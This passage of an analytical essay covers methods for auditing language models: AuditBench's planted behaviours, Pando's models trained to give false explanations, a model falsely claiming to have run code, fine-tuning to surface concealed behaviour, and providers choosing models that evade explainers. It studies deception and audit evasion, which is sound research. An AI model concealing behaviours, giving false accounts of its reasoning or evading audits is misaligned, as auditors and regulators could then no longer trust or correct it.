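Text completion's overall success rate of 58.0 per cent also needs to be read with caution. The method succeeded on 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits of the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the other two must have been about 31 per cent. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may well write another when given the opening. Few real providers will have trained their model on such documents, so 31 per cent is probably the better guide.

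The scoring is also lenient, because nine wrong guesses are not penalised if the tenth is right. A regulator who received ten accusations against a bank's chatbot would still have to do most of the work of finding out which one, if any, was correct.

### Useful evidence that the auditor did not use

Some tools gave good evidence about a planted behaviour but didn't help the auditor find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and offer three explanations.

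The simplest explanation is that the auditor underused its tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the audited model would probably have produced anyway. This is why having a second model write the prompts made such a difference.

Tools could also distract the auditor. One configuration gave it summaries of conversations that another program, Petri, had already held with the model. Auditors with the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with plain chat, and half of these auditors used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. They found the model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, against 17 with plain chat, but found the model that withholds help from people who might harm animals in only 37, against 60. Steering models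 towards honesty harmed performance more, cutting overall success to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

The last explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. For the model with hard-coded answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew the behaviour would easily recognise these features as evidence of it, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed it.

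Sometimes the auditor did use the evidence from its tools. One model was sceptical of regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws. In 16 audits of the version with documents and weaker resistance, the auditor found this behaviour once with plain chat. It found it 8 times with the sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It found it 14 times with the activation oracle, though prefilling with a second model revealed it 15 times without access to activations.

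A more capable auditor might close part of the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. False confessions look harder to fix, because an auditor who doesn't already know the answer has no obvious way to tell them from true ones.

### The elicitation confounder

In the regulation example, the white-box tools found something that the right questions would also have uncovered. If prompting alone can bring out a behaviour, a gain from a white-box tool may only show that the auditor asked poor questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*. They object that AuditBench neither limits the number of queries nor controls what the models say about themselves, so it can't isolate what access to a model's internals adds.

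They also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the examiner has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's yes or no on that input. Call the highest accuracy that anyone could reach in predicting $Y$ without the tool $A_0$, and the highest accuracy with it $A_1$. The tool's contribution is then limited by

$$0\le A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

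Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information $W$ gives about $Y$ to someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The tool adds nothing if $I=0$, and at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, or 10 percentage points, if $I=0.02$.

To prove this, suppose that before using the tool the examiner gives "yes" a probability of $\eta$. Her best guess is right with probability $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$. If the tool moves her probability to $\eta'$, her accuracy rises on average by at most the average size of the move, $|\eta'-\eta|$. Pinsker's inequality implies that a large move requires a lot of information, and averaging over all cases gives the square root.

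Suppose she starts at even odds, and the tool leaves her 60 per cent sure of one answer or the other. Her accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The tool has supplied 0.0201 nats, for which the bound is 10.0 points, almost exactly what she gained. Now suppose she starts 90 per cent sure of one answer, and the tool moves her to 95 or 85 per cent with equal probability. It has supplied 0.0145 nats, for which the bound is 8.5 points, but her accuracy doesn't improve because she makes the same guess either way.

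The more an auditor learns from the model's own explanation, the less a tool can add. But the theorem assumes an auditor who makes perfect use of the evidence. A real auditor may overlook something in $D$ until a tool draws her attention to it, and her accuracy then improves even though $I$ is zero.

### Faithful, absent and false explanations

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car given its colour, price and mileage. Each model follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which uses between one and four of the facts. The models differ by design in how they explain their decisions. A third give the true rule when asked for a reason. Another third were not trained to give reasons and mostly produce nothing useful. The rest confidently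 cite a rule that uses none of the facts that matter.

An automated auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, together with the output of at most one tool for the same ten cases. One language model wrote down the rule it inferred, and another applied that rule to 90 new cases. These are the percentages of new decisions that the auditor predicted correctly:

| Information besides ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
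| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a refined form of the gradient, and circuit tracing is meant to map the steps by which a model reaches its output. The two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false. They also helped when explanations were faithful, but the auditor did even better by just asking the model. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit in any column.

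An examiner doesn't know which column she is in. Suppose a share $q$ of the models she meets explain themselves faithfully and the rest give false explanations. Asking the model beats relevance patching by 2.4 points in the first case and loses by 5.6 in the second, so it is the better policy only if

$$2.4\,q>5.6\,(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, } q>0.7$$

The threshold is approximate, because each percentage in the table has a margin of error of about two points. In a cooperative context $q$ may well be above 0.7, but in an adversarial one the examiner should plan for the last column, where relying on the model's own account was worse than having no explanation.

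To find out why the gradient methods did better, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a fact was in the rule, and how much on which fact it was. Being in the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, 19 per cent for the plain gradient and 2 per cent for the logit lens. Another 47 per cent of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact it was. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the prompt mentioned a fact, such as a price, whether or not the rule included it.

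A simple program that Zhong and colleagues included for comparison gives another reason for caution. It has no access to the model's internals, but it uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree and takes a vote among trees that fit the ten decisions. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three columns, close to or better than the plain gradient each time. Knowing the kind of rule therefore helped about as much as looking inside the model, which fits Günther and colleagues' argument that an examiner should first find out the model's class.

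Internal access also helped less when more decisions were available. With only three decisions, relevance patching added about 10 points for the models that gave no explanation or a false one. An examiner who can submit thousands of queries would probably gain little from internal access, at least if the rules are this simple. For a rule that uses four facts, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, not far above guessing.

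To check whether clumsy use of the tools explained the weak results, Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. The best of its 78 variants beat relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no new source of information in the model.

### Whether the test models have the behaviour

All these scores assume that the test models really have the behaviours that the researchers meant to plant.

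Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether models showed 13 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, it had to show the behaviour more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than the original model did, with the lower end of a 95 per cent interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included those for flattery, self-promotion, deferring to users and secret loyalty to Russia's interests.

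This is a serious problem for anyone who uses those six models, but it doesn't directly undermine AuditBench's main results, which come from the Llama versions. Kane and colleagues tested the versions built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every Llama version showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Their auditor also reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, which would be very unlikely if the models lacked those behaviours. But Kane and colleagues used a stricter test than comparison with the original model, and nobody seems to have applied it to the Llama versions.

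Training can also damage a test model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models that give no explanation. In general conversation, these models achieved 85.7 per cent of the original Gemma's score. Their written reasoning scored 46.7 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means that a judge can't tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 on the same rules with a different method, which recovered much of the loss.

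They reran nine tools on both sets. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, and the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. So part of the logit lens's poor results in Pando may come from the models' loss of general abilities. In a separate collection of 19 test models, the logit lens also did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

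This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools that perform poorly in such a simple and favourable setting are unlikely to work in real audits. The argument holds only if the setting is favourable to every tool, and a small, damaged model may have been harder to study with the logit lens than a healthy one.

Wang and colleagues also built their own test models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with biases that a medical model might pick up. One bias favours diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, one favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and one favours low doses for Asian patients. They audited 163 versions of these models. Black-box audits did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79), which is another example of the elicitation confounder. White-box tools helped with audits of the race bias, but steering made audits of the age bias worse.

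Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a test model predicts how much the tools will reveal. Their data support this only loosely, because the direction of the correlation varies. The tools revealed more about race-biased models that had better medical knowledge, but less about gender-biased models that were better at conversation. They acknowledge that these are correlations. An examiner can learn from them that results depend on how researchers trained the test models, but not how to correct for this.

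### Behaviour that nobody planted

A bank's chatbot is more likely to have picked up a fault by accident than to have had one planted by a researcher. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on a single behaviour tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier for white-box tools to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model pick out surprising answers and look for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, so the misleading names had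 evidently caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. An auditor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved it by at most 15. They compared auditors who had only the conversation with auditors who could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour, but none helped here on either of two models, and this held for auditors from three different companies.

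Karvonen and colleagues plausibly explain that if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, the word may show up in the activations when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an unplanted behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in 0.6 per cent of cases.

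The study tests whether success on planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises by itself, and for these tools it didn't. It doesn't test concealment, because these models weren't concealing anything. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. The auditors could also use the tools only for reading, because changing the prompt or the activations would have amounted to running the experiment. An examiner with query access should run such experiments.

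The same work casts some doubt on a model's own account even when it has no incentive to mislead. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. Other researchers have found signs of self-knowledge in narrower tests, so the question remains open, but an examiner shouldn't assume that a model's account of its reasons is more accurate than a careful observer's.

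The method that Kane and colleagues were testing when they screened AuditBench takes a different approach. The examiner writes examples of a behaviour she suspects and briefly trains a copy of the model on them, letting only a small fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters change. If the model already has the behaviour in some situations, a little training should be enough to bring it out everywhere. Let $e_p$ be how strongly the copy shows the behaviour afterwards, and $e_1$ the same figure when all the trainable parameters can change. The measure is

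$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

A value near 1 suggests the model already had the behaviour, while a value near 0 suggests it had to learn it. Kane and colleagues first tried the training method on five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two models in each pair, but the training method succeeded. It also distinguished the original Qwen from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening.

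It also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts on which the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code that it never ran, but none on which it lashes out in anger or recommends hard drugs. With $p=0.05$, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

These results are promising, but the task is easier than AuditBench's, where the auditor has to discover the behaviour. Kane and colleagues' examiner already suspects it and only has to confirm it. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method flags a harmless model or misses a harmful one, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The examiner also needs permission to train a copy of the model. A provider could grant this without revealing the parameters, but few examiners have it today.

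## Whether to score the explanation or the verdict it leads to

AuditBench scores a tool by whether the auditor who uses it names the right behaviour. Most other tests so far score how faithful the explanation is. A tool can do well on one score and badly on the other, because an auditor may learn nothing useful from a faithful explanation, or may happen to reach the right verdict from an unfaithful one.

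### An explanation as a signal

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue for scoring the decision an explanation leads to. They treat an explanation as a signal, which is information someone receives before acting. An evaluator has to specify the possible states $s$ of the world (a payment is fraudulent or legitimate), the available actions $a$ (block or approve), the utility $u(a,s)$ of each combination, and how likely each signal is in each state.

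An ideal decision-maker who knows all these probabilities and sees a signal $V$ can expect a utility of

$$R_V=\mathbb E_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb E\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

Without any signal, she takes whichever action is best on average and expects $R_\varnothing=\max_a\mathbb E[u(a,s)]$. Let $X$ be the features of the case, $A^H$ the decisions that people make without the explanation, and $B_{\text{with}}$ and $B_{\text{without}}$ the average utility that people achieve in an experiment with and without it. The framework then has three main quantities:

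$$\Delta_{\text{best}}=R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad \Delta_{\text{new}}=R_X-R_{A^H},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{best}}$ is the most anyone could gain by using the features perfectly, $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the part of that gain people don't already get from their own decisions, and $\Delta_{\text{observed}}$ is the gain the explanation produced in practice.

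Suppose half of all payments are fraudulent and utility is the share of correct decisions. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and perfect use of the data would be right 80 per cent. Analysts get 70 per cent of each kind of payment right without explanations and 73 per cent with them. Then $\Delta_{\text{best}}$ is 30 points, $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is 10 and $\Delta_{\text{observed}}$ is 3. A reader given only the 3-point figure couldn't tell whether the explanations were poor or had little room to help.

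An evaluator can calculate the first two before showing anyone an explanation. Guo and colleagues did this for an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. People's own decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations, so a pilot without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result. The effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

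### When the question is about the model

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the features $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat Y$ gains nothing from an explanation $Z$:

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

The explainer computed $Z$ from the features and the prediction, so the person receiving it could have computed it herself. On this view, explanations help only because real people can't extract everything from the data unaided.

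That holds for an analyst judging a payment, but not for an examiner judging a model. The proof assumes the model is fixed and known, but the examiner doesn't know which model the bank is running, and the explanation also depends on the model. In the military service example, two models make the same decision about every applicant, yet marginal SHAP explains them differently. Even an ideal examiner therefore learns something from the explanation that she couldn't learn from the applicants and the decisions made about them. This means $R_X$ is not an upper limit for her, and the benchmark has to include $Z$.

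One of the paper's demonstrations is an audit of this kind. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then asked a judge which of them had written a given text. The judge, a language model standing in for a person, also saw between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder. The useful information in these features levelled off at three. The judge gained nothing from one or two features and only 4 percentage points from five, well short of what the features would have allowed. This gap resembles the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench, but its size may not apply to human examiners.

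### Trials with fraud analysts

An early trial with professionals suggested that explanations might partly undo the harm of showing them a model's score. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three fraud analysts to review payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. Half the payments were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for models built from decision trees.

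The analysts were right 62.0 per cent of the time with only the data. Adding the score lowered this to 51.0 per cent, about as good as guessing, and adding explanations raised it to between 56.5 and 59.7 per cent. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue that mistakes would cost. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.

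| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
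| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations. They still felt more confident with the real ones, and said they were sure of their decision 36 per cent of the time with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

The table also shows how much depends on the choice of utility. LIME has both the highest accuracy and the largest loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent payment of value $v$ costs the retailer $3v$, that blocking a legitimate one costs $0.8v$, and that a legitimate customer is worth $4v$ including later purchases. The share of revenue lost is then

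$$\frac{3\sum_{\text{fraud approved}}v_i+0.8\sum_{\text{legitimate blocked}}v_i}{4\sum_{\text{legitimate}}v_i}$$

An analyst who approved everything would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than in any condition in the table. But if all payments were the same size, she would lose $0.45/3.4$, or 13.2 per cent, also more than in any condition.

Both trials had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison. The second trial is still the better guide, because it had more payments per condition and its placebos show what happens when an explanation has no useful content.

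### Later trials in medicine and with language models

Results in medicine are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent, but adding explanations did not raise it further. In a later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to AI support raised balanced accuracy from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, although 20 of the 76 did worse with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, not a significant improvement.

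Explanations written by language models are harder to test, because asking for an explanation can change the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent otherwise. An advantage remained after they adjusted for this difference, but they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all versions of the model's output were right or all were wrong.

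The most worrying result for an examiner comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 320 people predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations didn't change their accuracy, but made them follow the AI's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no sign that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

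It may help people to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with explanations to combining independent human and AI judgments. Combining independent judgments was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons.

In all these trials, users were judging a patient, a payment or a student, and nobody had picked the model to mislead them. The trials show that plausible explanations often fail to improve decisions, but they don't measure how well an examiner would judge a model that a provider had chosen with her test in mind.

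### How the provider's choice changes the verdict

An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose one model in five is biased, and on test models an explainer flags 90 per cent of the biased ones and 10 per cent of the clean ones. Of 1,000 models, 200 are biased and 800 are clean. The explainer leaves 20 of the biased models and 720 of the clean ones unflagged, so an unflagged model has a $20/740$, or 2.7 per cent, chance of being biased.

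Now let a share $c$ of the biased providers choose a model that the explainer never flags. The probability becomes

$$P(\text{biased}\mid\text{no flag})=\frac{20+180c}{740+180c}$$

Whether the examiner should still accept unflagged models depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the penalty is 5 units for accepting a biased model and 1 unit for rejecting a clean one. She should then accept a model only if the chance that it is biased is below $1/(1+5)$, or 16.7 per cent. Without the explainer, every model has a 20 per cent chance of being biased, so she would reject them all, for a total penalty of 800 units. The table shows the results if she instead rejects only the flagged models.

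| Biased providers who choose a model that is never flagged | Chance that an unflagged model is biased | Cost per 1,000 models | Compared with rejecting all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% | 180 | 620 saved |
| Half | 13.3% | 630 | 170 saved |
| All | 21.7% | 1,080 | 280 lost |

The explainer has the same score on the test models in every row. Once more than about 69 per cent of biased providers choose such a model, an examiner who goes by the flags does worse than one who has no explainer. In the last row, the explainer flags some clean models and no biased ones, so the absence of a flag is slight evidence of bias. An examiner who knew this would do best to accept the flagged models and reject the rest. Providers would presumably adapt again as soon as they heard about it.

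The result depends on how bad each mistake is. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 unit, the examiner without an explainer should accept every model, for a total loss of 200. Following the explainer's flags halves this loss when no provider conceals anything, but reduces it by only 10 units when half the biased providers do. If accepting a biased model is more than 36 times as bad as rejecting a clean one, she should reject every model even when no provider conceals anything, so the explainer doesn't help her.

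When the costs are unknown, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's value at every belief threshold at which a decision-maker might switch between the two actions, and reporting the lowest value. An examiner would have to exclude extreme thresholds, where ordinary evidence never changes the decision and the value is always zero. She could likewise report the worst result over the range of $c$ she finds plausible. The framework doesn't include this step because it takes the relation between signals and states as given, but in an adversarial context the provider can change that relation after seeing the test.

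### Choosing what to explain

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, include the provider's response in the design of the explanation. In their economic model, a regulator sees only a summary of a lender's scoring model, namely a linear regression of its scores on a few variables $x_S$. She decides what the summary must look like, and the lender picks the most accurate model that complies. The result is

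$$f(x)=\underbrace{x_S^{\top}\beta}_{\text{set by the regulator}}+\underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{left to the lender}}$$

A regulator should pick the variables that best predict the difference between the model the lender wants and the model she wants. If she is worried about unequal treatment of a minority, these are the variables that best predict who belongs to it, even if they explain little of a typical score. Blattner and colleagues prove that it is generally wrong to pick the variables that reproduce as much of the scores as possible, as a regulator who cared only about faithfulness would.

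The test used about 300,000 credit records with more than 500 variables. An unregulated lender would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The most faithful summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted one almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a simple, readable model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse, which counts against requiring such models everywhere.

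Their lender wants accurate predictions and has no wish to discriminate. A hostile lender could use $r(x)$ to create a gap, but regression limits how large it can be. Since $r$ is uncorrelated with the chosen variables, the difference in average score that it adds between the groups is at most

$$\sigma_r\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of $r$, $q$ is the minority's share of applicants, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that the chosen variables explain. With $\sigma_r=0.1$ and $q=0.2$, the limit is 0.25 if the variables reveal nothing about group membership and 0.125 if $R^2$ is 0.75. It falls to zero if they reveal it completely. In that case the regulator knows each applicant's group and could measure the gap directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

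### What a score for the verdict leaves out

People can make better decisions with an explanation that is not faithful at all. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone did barely better than chance. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. An evaluator who looked only at decisions might have recommended random highlighting. A placebo condition guards against this, but choosing the placebo requires judging the explanations themselves to know which are uninformative.

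Scores for the verdict also depend on both the quality of the explainer and the skill of its user. The framework partly separates them by measuring what an ideal user could learn from the explanation alone, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$. If this value is large but people don't improve, they are failing to use the information in the explanation. If it is small, the explanation may still help people make better use of the features, which accounted for most of the possible gain in the hotel-review experiment. $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ is difficult to estimate when every explanation is different, because an ideal user would then seem to know the right answer to every case in the data. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar explanations, so the estimate depends partly on how they form the groups.

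To score verdicts, an evaluator also needs to know the right ones. The retailer eventually learned which payments were fraudulent, but nobody tells an examiner whether the bank's model is biased. She can measure her accuracy only on models with planted behaviour, and must then assume that the bank's model resembles them. She can at least partly check the faithfulness of the bank's own explanations without knowing the right verdict, for example with AXE.

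When verdicts are poor, it is hard to tell why from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the 2021 trial may have confused the analysts, who expected far less fraud, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm this. Testing the explanation itself can sometimes show what went wrong. For instance, Bilodeau and colleagues' proof identifies which properties of an attribution method can leave its reader doing no better than guessing.

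Finally, a refused applicant has a claim to a true explanation under the EU Court of Justice's ruling, whether or not the explanation improves anyone's decision. The bank can't excuse a false explanation by showing that most readers of its letters reach the right conclusion.
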